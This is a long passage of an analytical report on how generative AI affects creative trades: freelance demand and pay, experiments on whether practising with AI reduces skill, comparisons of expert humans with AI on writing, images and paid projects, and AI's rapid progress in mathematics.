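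Only three of the 30 interviewees described pressure on prices directly, and their accounts of clients are second-hand. The interviews show how commoditisation could work in a negotiation, but not how common it is. Hasan suggests measuring the share of jobs that new accounts win, which would show whether beginners are being shut out, but none of the four platform studies reports it.

### Why experienced employees fared better

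In the American payroll data, young workers in jobs exposed to AI lost ground while experienced ones did not. On Upwork, the freelancers with the best records lost at least as much as the rest. Both findings can be true if experience protects employees but not freelancers.

The best explanation is probably that freelancers sell single tasks, while employees do whole jobs. A senior copywriter at an agency can give AI the routine drafts and spend more time on clients and ideas. A copy editor on Upwork who sells only copy-editing has no other work to turn to when the client uses AI instead. The client can use AI in place of even a skilled freelancer, much as a senior can use it in place of a junior. Teutloff and colleagues' finding that the losses were concentrated in short jobs fits this explanation.

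Some evidence from Beijing suggests that the reward for skill can fall outside freelance platforms as well. *Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing* (2026) reports that the wage gain associated with AI exposure is smaller for more educated workers and where competition for jobs is fiercer. But education is a different kind of skill from experience, because formal education teaches mostly codified knowledge, which AI may replace more easily than what an art director learns in fifteen years of work.

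A similar distinction may explain part of the conflict. Clients can learn from good reviews that a freelancer will deliver clean copy on time, and AI offers much of that for almost nothing. Reviews are a weaker guide to tacit knowledge, such as knowing which of ten headlines will work. In Hui and colleagues' data, higher success rates were associated with larger losses, but the number of past jobs, which is closer to experience, made no significant difference. Siddiq and Zhang's results can't settle the matter, because the contributions of reviews, credentials and self-descriptions all fell by similar amounts and none of them measures tacit knowledge directly.

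Timing explains less, because the effects in Siddiq and Zhang's study were largest in the last year of their data, when experienced employees were still doing relatively well. Hui and colleagues' data end in April 2023, when the tools were new, and one might have expected expertise to become more valuable after that, as clients learned what AI does badly.

A staff art director's experience may therefore remain valuable while a freelance illustrator's loses value. This matters because so many creative workers freelance. The payroll results are a better guide to agencies and studios, while the Upwork results are a better guide to people who sell individual articles, pictures or translations.

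### The incentive to become skilled

Commoditisation can reduce the future supply of experts even if beginners still find work. Suppose a competent freelance copywriter earns 30 dollars an hour, an excellent one earns 50, and each sells 1,000 hours a year. The excellent copywriter earns 20,000 dollars more a year. If that difference lasts indefinitely, it is worth 200,000 dollars today at a discount rate of 10%. Becoming excellent is then a good investment if it costs 60,000 dollars in unpaid practice and lost work.

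Suppose clients choose more by price, and the excellent copywriter can charge only 35 dollars an hour. Excellence is now worth 50,000 dollars but costs 60,000 to reach, so a beginner who cares only about money would stop at competent. Copywriters who are already excellent have paid that cost and would keep doing excellent work for the extra five dollars an hour, so clients would notice no shortage until these copywriters retired. *From Producing to Validating* makes the related argument that freelancers under pressure to survive retreat from learning in depth, which lowers their value further.

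Some evidence suggests that the reward for skill has not shrunk. Axios' *AI job substitution is real, but narrow, per new study* (2025) reports Upwork data in which AI replaced simple, repetitive work while demand for AI-related work grew. 9am.works, a company blog, reports from Upwork's 2026 index that complex work done with AI earned 45% more in the first quarter of 2026, while simple AI work earned 28% less than a year earlier. Upwork has an interest in persuading freelancers that they can still do well, but Demirci and colleagues also found that the remaining jobs were more complex and better paid.

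The reward for skill could be shrinking in simple work while growing in complex work. A beginner would then gain little from getting somewhat better at logos, but a lot from becoming good enough to design a whole brand identity. Reaching that level is difficult because the small jobs that used to pay for the practice are disappearing. Teutloff and colleagues cite a study by Lysyakov and Viswanathan of a platform where designers faced competition from image-generating AI. The stronger designers moved to more complex tasks, and the weaker ones left.

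## Whether people who practise with AI still acquire the skill

Beginners who do find a first job or client now do much of the work with AI. A junior copywriter can ask a chatbot for twenty headlines and send the best three to the client. Researchers who study this kind of work measure three outcomes, and a person can do well on one and badly on another. Performance with AI is how good the three headlines are. Unaided performance is how well the junior writes headlines without AI. The ability to judge AI's work is how well the junior can tell which of the twenty are best and fix what is wrong with them.

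A junior needs skill of their own to add anything to what AI produces alone. Performing well with AI doesn't make them worth hiring, because anyone with the same chatbot could produce similar headlines. Deskilling means losing a skill, or failing to acquire it, because a machine does the work that exercised it.

### Which parts of practice AI takes over

People learn a craft by trying something, getting it wrong, finding out why and trying again. A junior writes a headline, a senior points out that it could advertise any car, and the junior writes a more specific one. After enough rounds, the junior notices the fault without help.

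AI can improve some of these steps. A senior may have ten minutes a week for a junior's headlines, while a chatbot can criticise all of them at once and show a better version of each. But a junior who asks the chatbot to write the headline makes no attempt, so has no mistake to learn from. A junior who uses AI for criticism and one who uses it to write may hand in equally good headlines, so researchers have to test them without AI to find out what each has learned.

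### Experiments in which people learned less

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tested almost a thousand high school students in Turkey, who practised maths with a plain chatbot, a version that acted as a tutor, or no AI. Students with the plain chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than those without AI, but then scored 17% lower on an unaided test (KQED, *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests*).

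The tutor version gave hints instead of answers. Its users solved 127% more practice problems and did as well on the test as students who had practised alone. The hints therefore prevented the harm, but *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) cautions that this is not evidence that the tutor improved unaided learning.

The plain chatbot was right only 51% of the time, and students copied its mistakes, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. They might have done better with a more accurate chatbot. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* by giving their AI assistant the correct solution to every question. Adults recruited online solved fraction problems, some with the assistant, which disappeared without warning for the last three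 questions.

In the first experiment, people who had used AI solved 57% of the last questions, and people who had worked alone solved 74%. But the researchers had dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems or failed an attention check. These exclusions removed 43 of the 163 people who worked alone and only 6 of the 191 who could get answers from AI, so more of the weakest people remained in the AI group. In the second experiment, which tested 585 people's ability beforehand, the gap was 6 percentage points, compared with 17 in the first.

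In that experiment, 61% of the people with AI said they had mainly asked it for answers. They later solved 65% of the problems unaided, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints and 77% for the group without AI. People who had access to AI but chose not to use it solved 89%, although they had practised in much the same way as the group without AI. They were probably more able or more determined to begin with. The same may be true of those who asked only for hints, so their result does not show that hints are harmless.

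Some of the gap may also reflect effort more than ability. Participants earned the same however many problems they solved, and those who had relied on AI for answers skipped more of the last questions. A junior who has to write a headline for a client can't skip it, so the gap may be smaller at work.

### Programmers learning a new tool

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports an experiment closer to learning on the job. In it, 52 programmers worked on two tasks that required Trio, a library of ready-made Python code that none of them had used before. Half had a chatbot that could write the complete solution. Everyone had up to 35 minutes and was told to finish as fast as they could, then took a quiz without AI.

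Programmers with the chatbot scored about 50% on the quiz, and those without it scored about 65%. The paper gives the difference as 17%, but the difference it reports in points, 4.15 out of 27, is 15%. The gap is 0.74 standard deviations, which means the average programmer without AI scored higher than about 77% of those with it. The chatbot users weren't significantly faster either, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to it.

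The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code. Programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to solve them alone, which Shen and Tamkin think is how they learned. More than half of the participants had at least seven years' experience, so most weren't juniors, but the group without AI did better at every level of experience.

The exact size of the effect is uncertain. Small trials that find an effect tend to overestimate it, and a pilot with only 20 people had produced a gap of 1.7 standard deviations. Results within the AI group also varied widely, depending on how people used the chatbot.

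| Use of the chatbot | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
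| Had it write the code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The twelve people in the last three rows averaged 69%, slightly more than those who had no AI. Two of them let the chatbot write the code and then asked it questions until they understood the code, so a person can apparently learn from work that AI did first. But these groups are tiny, and the people who asked good questions may already have been better programmers.

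### Experiments in which people learned more

Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025) found the opposite with cover letters in *Coach not crutch*. They first taught 2,238 adults five principles of good professional writing, such as keeping it short and making it easy to read. One group then practised on a badly written letter with an AI tool that rewrote it according to the principles, a second practised alone, and a third didn't practise. Everyone then revised another letter without AI.

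People who had practised with AI wrote better letters than those who had practised alone, by 0.38 standard deviations, and the advantage was just as large a day later. They had also done less work, making about a quarter as many keystrokes. By the next day, people who had practised alone were no better than those who hadn't practised at all.

That last finding probably explains the result. People who practised alone for four minutes got little feedback, while the AI tool gave its users a good example to compare with their own attempt. In a later experiment, people who only read an AI-written example improved as much as those who used the tool.

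GPT-4o graded the letters on the same five principles the tool applied. Human judges read the letters in pairs and chose which applicant to interview. They also slightly preferred the AI group, choosing its letters 54% of the time, against 50% for people who had practised alone.

The choice of judge matters more in another of these experiments, which compared AI with feedback from professional editors averaging 25 years' experience. GPT-4o scored the AI group 0.2 standard deviations higher, but human judges were equally likely to interview people from either group. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that AI teaches writing better than an experienced editor.

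Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Those allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test immediately afterwards and 3.9 points higher a week later. The essays they wrote without AI a week later were also better, by 0.24 standard deviations.

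Most of the students who used AI worked with it rather than having it do the work for them. The 9% who had it write for them, about seven people, handed in better essays in the first session but lost that advantage a week later. A group this small gives only weak evidence about the effects of delegating.

The instructions may explain much of the difference from Shen and Tamkin's result. The students knew that their main task was to learn and that their pay depended on the tests, while the programmers were told to finish quickly. Students with and without AI also spent the same time on the assignment, but those with AI spent less of it writing and more of it reading. At an agency, a junior who saves time on one job will often spend it on the next job instead of on study.

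### Experience and prior knowledge

Other experiments with working adults give mixed results. Shen and Tamkin cite a study by Wu and co-authors in which AI improved work such as Facebook posts and welcome emails, but people did no better on later tasks done without it. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), adults used AI on a work task and then answered questions about the task unaided. Contractor and Reyes report that those with less education kept some of their gains.

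They also cite a 2026 experiment by Autor and co-authors in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers, but not of junior ones. If that holds in creative trades, an experienced art director would learn more from AI's drafts than a beginner would. A senior lawyer can see why a draft is good, and the people who wrote cover letters had just had a lesson in what to look for. A junior with neither the experience nor the lesson may not see what makes the draft good.

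The best-known workplace evidence of learning from AI comes from customer support. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied agents who received AI-suggested replies during conversations. The agents resolved about 15% more problems on average, and kept some of their gains when the system was down. Contractor and Reyes describe this as consistent with learning. The agents still had to decide what to send, and each suggestion gave them a timely example while they were helping a real customer.

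However, good replies to common questions are fairly easy to imitate. A support agent who has seen a clear explanation of a refund can reuse it, but a copywriter has to write a new headline each time.

### Coming up with ideas

*Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (Kumar, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens to creative thinking after AI help ends. In one experiment, 460 people thought of unusual uses for everyday objects such as a shoe or a tyre. For three rounds, some saw a list of ideas from AI, some saw a list of strategies for thinking of their own, and some had no help. Everyone then did a final round without help.

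People who had seen the strategies went on to produce less original ideas than those who had worked alone, and their ideas were more alike. Those who had seen ready-made ideas did not differ significantly from those without help. A second experiment used word puzzles, such as finding the word that goes with "shelf", "log" and "worm" ("book"). Previous guidance lowered unaided accuracy by about 11 percentage points, while ready-made answers had no significant effect.

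This seems to contradict the maths trial, in which hints were better than answers. But the guidance in these experiments was a fixed block of text that didn't respond to anything the person had tried, and reading it took up part of the one or two minutes allowed. A senior who reads out a list of techniques while a junior is trying to think probably wouldn't help either. Kumar and colleagues also suggest that reading the guidance may have tired people out.

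In *When ChatGPT is gone*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) followed 61 students. About half used ChatGPT for creative tasks on days 2 to 6, while the others worked alone. Both groups took tests without ChatGPT on day 7 and again about a month later.

 

ChatGPT users did much better while they had it, but most of the advantage disappeared when they lost access. Liu, Zhou and colleagues write that the two groups no longer differed, but their results include two small advantages for former ChatGPT users, one on each date. With eleven comparisons, these could easily be chance. Five days with ChatGPT therefore did not measurably reduce the quality of the students' own ideas. However, the ideas of former ChatGPT users were still more alike a month later, with an average similarity of 0.39 against 0.33, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. This might matter in creative work that depends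 on originality, even if no individual junior got worse.

The evidence on design is thinner. In *Creativity in the Age of AI*, Fu, Bin and colleagues (2024) had 36 designers make social media adverts, once with an image generator and once without. Reviewers from the client organisation found the AI-assisted adverts more creative and weirder, but no more useful. After each 25-minute session, the designers listed unusual uses for objects and solved anagrams, and using AI made no overall difference to how well they did. The third of them who were new to AI design tools came up with more ideas after using one. But solving anagrams is a poor test of whether someone can lay out a poster, so this study doesn't show how AI affects design skill.

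### Learning to judge AI's work

Many employers expect juniors to move from making first drafts to choosing and correcting AI's drafts. Shen and Tamkin's chatbot users fell furthest behind in a skill of this kind, finding faults in code. The people listing unusual uses for objects also made poor use of AI's ideas, which were nearly half a point more original than their own on a five-point scale. They were allowed to use these ideas but handed in less original ones, either because they didn't recognise which were better or because they preferred their own.

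Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026), in *Who Thinks First?*, tested judgement directly. They had 398 people write a short essay about the four-day working week from four summaries of research. Some wrote alone, some used a chatbot from the start, and others used a chatbot that would write text only after they had stated a position and given a reason for it. The participants then worked without AI to check eight AI-written passages about the same research, four of which contained deliberate errors.

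People who had to think before using the chatbot checked the passages faster than those who had it from the start, and had the highest accuracy for the time they spent. They were also faster than a group who could discuss the essay with the chatbot throughout but could get it to write text only after a similar delay, regardless of what they had written themselves. The delay alone therefore doesn't explain the result. The people who thought first had probably got to know the research better while writing. But they spent longer on their essays and about the same time overall, so the benefit was a shift of effort towards the beginning.

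In *From Producing to Validating*, Nakul Rajpal argues that freelancers are losing the practice that judgement depends on. Clients generate a draft with AI, notice that it sounds machine-written, and pay a freelancer less to repair it than they used to pay for an original. Content writers used to improve by writing, but they now spend those hours removing errors. Clients treat this as work almost anyone can do, although finding a mistake in a fluent text can take more care than writing the text.

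Rajpal's position paper draws on interviews that were still in progress, so it doesn't show how many freelancers this affects. It also leaves open whether people can learn from checking AI's work. The programmers who questioned the chatbot about its code did learn, but they had time to ask. A freelancer on a low fixed fee has a reason to fix the obvious errors and move on. Rajpal expects AI to take over the correcting as well, which would leave such a freelancer without the old skill or a new one to replace it.

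### Longer exposure at work

Experienced people may lose skills too. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors in Poland who perform colonoscopies to look for growths that can turn into cancer. Before their clinics introduced AI that highlights suspicious spots, the doctors found such growths in about 28% of patients. Afterwards, they found them in about 22% of patients when working without the AI.

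Liu, Christian and colleagues class this evidence as correlational because nobody assigned the AI at random, and the patients or the doctors' workload may have changed at the same time. If AI did cause the fall, any effect on juniors in creative trades would be indirect. Seniors who no longer draw or write without AI may become worse at explaining to juniors what is wrong with a drawing or text.

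The surgical robot in Beane's research took practice away from trainees because senior surgeons no longer needed their help, much as AI lets an art director work without a junior. In *Shadow Learning* (2019), based on two years of observation and on interviews at teaching hospitals, Beane found that only a minority of trainees became competent with the robot. This minority specialised early, learned from simulators and videos, and operated with little supervision, often against the norms of their training. Some people therefore find another way to learn when they lose the usual one, but a hospital that relies on this will train fewer surgeons.

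Software engineers describe a milder change in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026). They say that with AI they read documentation less and learn new programming languages less thoroughly, but get better at planning software and directing AI. Planning and directing may matter more if AI is always available. But the engineers are reporting their own impressions, and people are poor judges of what they have failed to learn.

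*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of the programming contest site Codeforces over a longer period, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice looked more typical of the AI era improved more slowly, except for those on the rosters of two elite competitions. The elite users may have used AI to support their practice, while others used it as a replacement. However, the researchers inferred AI use from practice records, and some users may have changed how they practised because they were losing interest.

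### When AI teaches and when it replaces learning

Whether AI takes over the step a person needs to practise seems to matter more than whether it gives hints or answers. Hints are not always better, as the cover letters and the word puzzles show. A finished cover letter shows fairly well how to write one, so reading a good example can replace some of the practice. Lira and colleagues doubt that this would work as well in maths or programming, where the answer often doesn't reveal how someone reached it. Drawing is probably more like programming, because looking at a finished figure doesn't train the hand.

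Learners also do better when they can't get help whenever they want. In a three-month trial in chess clubs, players with AI help on demand improved by 30% and those with controlled help by 64%, according to Knowledge at Wharton. The on-demand group also practised less, according to INSEAD Knowledge. The maths trial supports the same conclusion. Both trials assigned people to a type of help, so they are better evidence than comparisons between people who chose to ask for hints and people who chose to ask for answers.

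AI is therefore most likely to help a junior learn if they already know what good work looks like, make an attempt first, and have time to compare that attempt with AI's version. It is most likely to replace learning when a junior has a deadline and an employer who looks only at the result. Many first jobs in agencies and studios are like this, which gives some support to the fears of D&AD's interviewees about lost practice. But routine work before AI may not have taught juniors much either if nobody corrected it, since the people who practised cover letters alone learned little.

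### From an hour's practice to years of training

Most of these experiments lasted about an hour, so they don't show how AI affects learning over a career. A programmer who learns less about Trio in one session may catch up the next time they use it. Or each gap in their knowledge may make the next task harder to understand without AI, so that the losses add up. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes why we can't tell from existing data which happens. Controlled experiments measure learning but are small and short, while AI companies' usage records cover huge numbers of people but don't measure what they learned.

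A better study would follow juniors in agencies and studios for at least three years. One group could draft its own work before turning to AI, while the other used AI from the start. Forbidding half of them to use AI wouldn't work. In Shen and Tamkin's first two pilots, 35% and then about 25% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, even though the sessions were short.

Each year, both groups could spend a day on a client's brief without AI, and experienced creative directors could judge the results without knowing who made them. The juniors should also correct AI drafts with known faults. A third test would compare what the juniors produce using AI with what AI produces alone, since a junior who does worse unaided could still add more to AI's work. The researchers would have to keep testing people who leave the trade, because otherwise the group that lost more of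 its weaker juniors would appear to have learned more.

Such a trial would need about 390 juniors in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, about the size in the second fractions experiment. The total of 780 is more than a quarter of all the employees aged 25 and under in the IPA's 2025 census. The trial would need even more people if all the juniors at an agency had to follow the same rule, because they share seniors and clients.

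AI would also improve during the three years. A junior might start by correcting a chatbot's obvious mistakes and end up working with one whose mistakes are rare and hard to see. Researchers would therefore need to add new juniors to the trial every year to separate the effects of longer practice from those of better AI.

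## Whether the best practitioners still do better than AI

Creative people who aren't worried about AI often say that the best in their trade still do better work than it does. They may mean any of three things:

1. The best people produce better work than AI does alone.
2. Skilled people using AI produce better work than unskilled people using it.
3. Buyers notice the difference and pay for it.

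Any of these can be true without the others. Professional illustrators might all prefer one illustrator's book covers to anything AI makes, but if readers buy just as many copies with an AI cover, the publisher has no reason to pay her. An art director might get better pictures out of an image generator than a trainee does, yet the client needs neither of them if a language model can write instructions that get better pictures from the same generator.

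### Writers

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared AI with writers who had master's degrees in creative writing, many from leading American programmes. The writers and three AI models each wrote up to 450 words in the style of one of 50 acclaimed authors, such as Han Kang or Salman Rushdie. Readers then chose between a human excerpt and an AI excerpt without knowing which was which. The readers were 28 trained writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated members of the public.

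At first the models had only a prompt with instructions and examples. In a second round, the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT, meaning they trained it further, on the complete works of the author it had to imitate. They did this for 30 of the authors. The table shows how often readers chose the AI's excerpt.

| Readers | AI model | Closer to the author's style | Better written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | Prompted | 29% | 27% |
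| General readers | Prompted | 51% | 57% |
| Trained writers | Fine-tuned | 74% | 58% |
| General readers | Fine-tuned | 80% | 70% |

The percentages for prompted AI are converted from the study's odds ratios. The trained writers picked the human excerpt between two and three times as often as the AI excerpt. Chakrabarty and colleagues describe this preference as six- to eight-fold, which is a ratio of odds and makes the preference sound bigger than it is.

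When AI was prompted but not fine-tuned, trained writers preferred the work of good human writers, while the public slightly preferred AI's prose. After fine-tuning, trained writers preferred AI's prose too, partly because fine-tuning removed habits such as clichés that had put them off. A program that detects AI text flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts and only 3% of the fine-tuned ones.

The study doesn't show that AI writes as well as Rushdie, because none of the excerpts was by Rushdie. The human competitors were talented graduates imitating somebody else's voice, and a graduate who writes well in her own voice may be mediocre at imitating others. A 450-word passage also doesn't test whether a writer can sustain a plot. On the other hand, the models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which are very old by the standards of late 2026, so the poor performance of prompted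 AI is probably weak evidence about current models.

Fine-tuning also depends on books that an author has already written. A model can imitate Han Kang for a few dozen dollars because her books are available to train on. If fewer people become authors with their own voice, there will be fewer new voices to train on, and the study gives no evidence that AI can invent a new voice.

### Artists and laypeople with the same image generator

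Eisenmann, Karjus and colleagues (2025), in *Expertise Elevates AI Usage*, tested whether artistic skill still helps when people make images with AI. They recruited 50 professional artists, with an average of 22 years in the visual arts, and 49 laypeople with similar levels of education. All participants used the same version of Stable Diffusion, an image generator. In one task, they described a picture to get the generator to reproduce it. In the other, they tried to steer the generator as far from a picture as possible, although the opening words of their prompt were fixed. Participants had two minutes and 30 words for each attempt.

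Software, not human judges, measured how similar each new image was to the original, on a scale where 1 means identical. The artists' copies were closer to the original than the laypeople's by about 0.03, and their images in the creative task were further from it by about 0.02. Both differences are statistically significant, but being an artist explained only about 3% of the variation in the copying task and 1% in the creative one. The artists were no better at choosing the best of the four images the generator produced, though the four were usually so alike that the choice made little difference.

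These results support the idea that skilled people get more out of AI. The test probably understates the artists' advantage, because they could not retouch an image, draw over it or try again with a better prompt, all of which they would do in a real commission. But a newer generator that handles clumsy prompts better might reduce that advantage. The software also scored images higher simply for being different, so we don't know whether anyone would have preferred the artists' pictures.

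Eisenmann and colleagues then gave both tasks to GPT-4o, which wrote prompts for the same generator. It did about as well as the artists at copying. In the creative task, it did better on average than either group, and its lead over the artists was larger than the artists' lead over the laypeople. The artists were more skilled than the laypeople, but a client who wanted a typical result could have used GPT-4o instead.

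Artists still made the best single images in both tasks. Eisenmann and colleagues point out that Koivisto and Grassini found the same pattern in 2023, with the most successful people ahead of AI even where AI was better on average. But the artists had more chances to produce something exceptional, because together they wrote about fifty prompts for each picture and GPT-4o wrote ten. Some of the top scorers on any one test will also have been lucky. To find out whether the most creative tenth of people reliably beat AI, researchers would have to pick them on one test and compare them with AI on another.

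The artists were also more varied as a group, and GPT-4o tended to repeat its strategies from one picture to the next. That repetition matters more to a client who commissions fifty illustrations than to one who needs a single picture.

Most tests of idea generation use ordinary people instead of professionals. For instance, Kumar and colleagues asked participants to think of unusual uses for everyday objects, and AI's ideas were clearly more original than theirs. This is good evidence that AI beats the average person at short exercises like this, but very weak evidence about how it compares with an advertising creative with ten years' experience.

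### Paid projects

Some newer tests use paid work. The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 freelance projects in fields such as graphic design, animation, architecture and audio. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese technology report on the index, the projects came from 358 freelancers on Upwork, were together worth over $144,000 and took a median of 11.5 hours. Human judges compare AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept AI's version. The judges presumably know which is which, so any dislike of AI would lower its score.

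When *Remote Labor Index*, the paper that introduced the test, came out in October 2025, the best AI agent matched the professional on 2.5% of projects. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did so on 15.8%, or about 38 of the 240, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic has since released two newer versions of Fable, so the current figure is probably higher.

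The human standard here is a competent freelancer, not the best designer, so AI still falls short of ordinary professionals on most complete projects. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different cut of stone. Fable 5's ring looked far better than those made by earlier AI models, but the prongs that hold the stone were crude. Fable 5 also made a one-minute animated advert for a tree surgeon, with smoother movement than before. The Center for AI Safety says a client would not have accepted either as finished work.

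AI's success rate did not fall as projects got longer. Digital art that takes a person hours may take a model minutes, but models still could not transcribe a piece of music, which a skilled person does quickly. AI therefore learns to do creative jobs in a different order than a beginner does. Some short, simple jobs may remain for juniors after AI has taken over longer ones.

AI scores much higher on GDPval, a test that OpenAI released in 2025, than on the Remote Labor Index. In GDPval, experts compare AI's work with a professional's across 44 occupations. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 set a record on the test in April 2026. *LLM Benchmark Watch* gives the score as 84.9%, the share of tasks on which the experts rated the model's work at least as good as the professional's. The same model scored 6.3% on the Remote Labor Index.

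GDPval tasks have clear instructions and mostly produce a document, a spreadsheet or a set of slides, whereas a Remote Labor Index project may require a working 3D file, a soundtrack and several rounds of checking in professional software. But neither test includes a client who changes their mind halfway through, and Brand and Burnham (2026) warn in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in both are too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI can do a whole job.

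OpenAI did not give a GDPval score when it announced GPT-6 Astra (EconoTimes, 2026). The testing company Artificial Analysis runs its own version, which compares models' work on 220 of the tasks and gives the models chess-style ratings on a scale anchored to human work (systems-analysis.ru, *GDPval-AA v2*). In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) rated Astra about 45 points below OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol, so Sol's work would win about 56% of comparisons between them. Astra took about half as many steps per task. Claude Opus 5.5 tops the current ranking with 1866 points.

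Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tried to automate its own staff by giving six models 11 tasks from its daily work, including designing graphics and drafting short articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would still have rejected or sent back every piece of work if a person had handed it in. In November, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that the newest models also fell short of the standard for employees.

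One task was to design a graphic in Epoch's house style, with plenty of examples to follow. Fable 5.1's chart was hard to read because it contained too much information, while Epoch's own designer made a clean, simple one. The models did better at coding and data analysis, where the task was clearly defined. But Epoch had already dropped a simpler charting task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right first time, and Epoch now partly automates that step. A designer with good judgement is still worth employing at Epoch, but AI is taking over the easy charts that a junior could have made.

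### What buyers can see

Creative workers who are better than AI can earn a living from that advantage only if buyers can see it or trust someone who can. The trained writers in Chakrabarty and colleagues' study agreed moderately well about which prompted excerpt was better. The general readers hardly agreed, scoring 0.08 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. A writer whom other writers consider clearly better may therefore gain nothing with the public.

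Whether the best practitioners keep an advantage over AI depends partly on who chooses the work. Most novelists reach their readers through an editor, who probably reads more like the trained writers. Award juries are experts too, and generative AI was less common among the D&AD winners than among all entries that declared AI. Skill gives less protection to a copywriter who writes product descriptions, because the text goes to people who don't care how it compares with another copywriter's. That fits the evidence from Upwork, where a good record did little to protect freelancers from AI.

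Fine-tuning a model on an author and generating 100,000 words of raw text cost a median of 81 dollars. Chakrabarty and colleagues put this at 0.3% of what their trained writers would charge for a manuscript of that length, which implies a fee of about 27,000 dollars. The 81 dollars don't include the labour of turning the raw text into a coherent novel. Even so, a human writer now has to be enough better than AI to justify a much higher price.

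Buyers can also miss a difference that will cost them money later. One project in the Remote Labor Index required a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture with an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to be based on was a crude, untextured block. A client who looked only at the picture would not have noticed the problem until they needed the model.

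Blind comparisons leave out the maker's name, which people do pay for. Someone waiting for the next Rushdie novel wants one that Rushdie wrote, and a machine's novel would not satisfy them even if it were just as good. This protects people who are already famous but not beginners, who need years of published work to become known.

### What happened in mathematics

Mathematics is the clearest case of AI overtaking the best people in a profession. In the middle of 2025, AI won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students. Sixteen months later, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI, or people relying heavily on it, had solved dozens of open problems within a few months.

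In October 2026, OpenAI published solutions or partial solutions to 372 open mathematics problems at once. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) write in *On mass-produced math* that at least three of them are at the level of the Fields Medal, the field's most famous prize, and estimate that each result cost very roughly 100 to 1,000 dollars in computing. Only 21% were counterexamples, so the model was mostly doing more than searching for a case that disproves a conjecture.

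The results astonished mathematicians. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Tim Santens writes that he had thought of one of them as "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer found one of his favourite tricks in two of OpenAI's solutions to unrelated problems. The trick replaces one kind of geometrical object with another from a distant branch of the subject. A mathematician's favourite tricks are about the closest thing the field has to an artist's style, and the model had picked up one of Sauer's and used it where he had not.

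In mathematics, AI went from the level of a gifted student to that of the best people in the world in little more than a year, which takes a person decades. That is a reason to doubt that AI will stay at the level of a gifted student in illustration or copywriting.

There is good reason to expect creative work to differ from mathematics, though, because a proof is either right or wrong. Leech and colleagues report that 42% of the October solutions came with a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on only about 9% of them. The failures did little harm, because it is possible to check which attempts worked. Developers can also train a model on such problems automatically by rewarding it for right answers.

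If an agency asked AI for 4,000 posters and 372 were brilliant, somebody would need to find those 372. Software is not yet good at this. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index and tuned it until it agreed with human judges about older models. It then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges passed 6.3%. The AI judge ranked the models in roughly the right order, but it couldn't operate professional software well enough to catch problems like the fake bathroom.

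How far this protects a trade depends on who judges the work. A company can show two versions of an online advert to a hundred thousand people and count the clicks, which makes the advert almost as easy to check as a proof. It can't test a new museum's brand identity that way, because a handful of people choose it once and the museum keeps it for twenty years. Taste by itself is not much of a barrier, since a cheap round of fine-tuning ChatGPT was enough to change expert readers' minds. AI will probably overtake the best people sooner in work that the public judges quickly and in large numbers than in work that a few experts judge slowly.

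AI's progress in mathematics is not enough to predict when it will match the best illustrators. According to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, GPT-6 Astra set a record on Epoch's index of mathematical ability in 2026 but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering. If a lead doesn't carry over even between two fields where computers can check much of the work, there is little hope of using it to predict a date for illustration.

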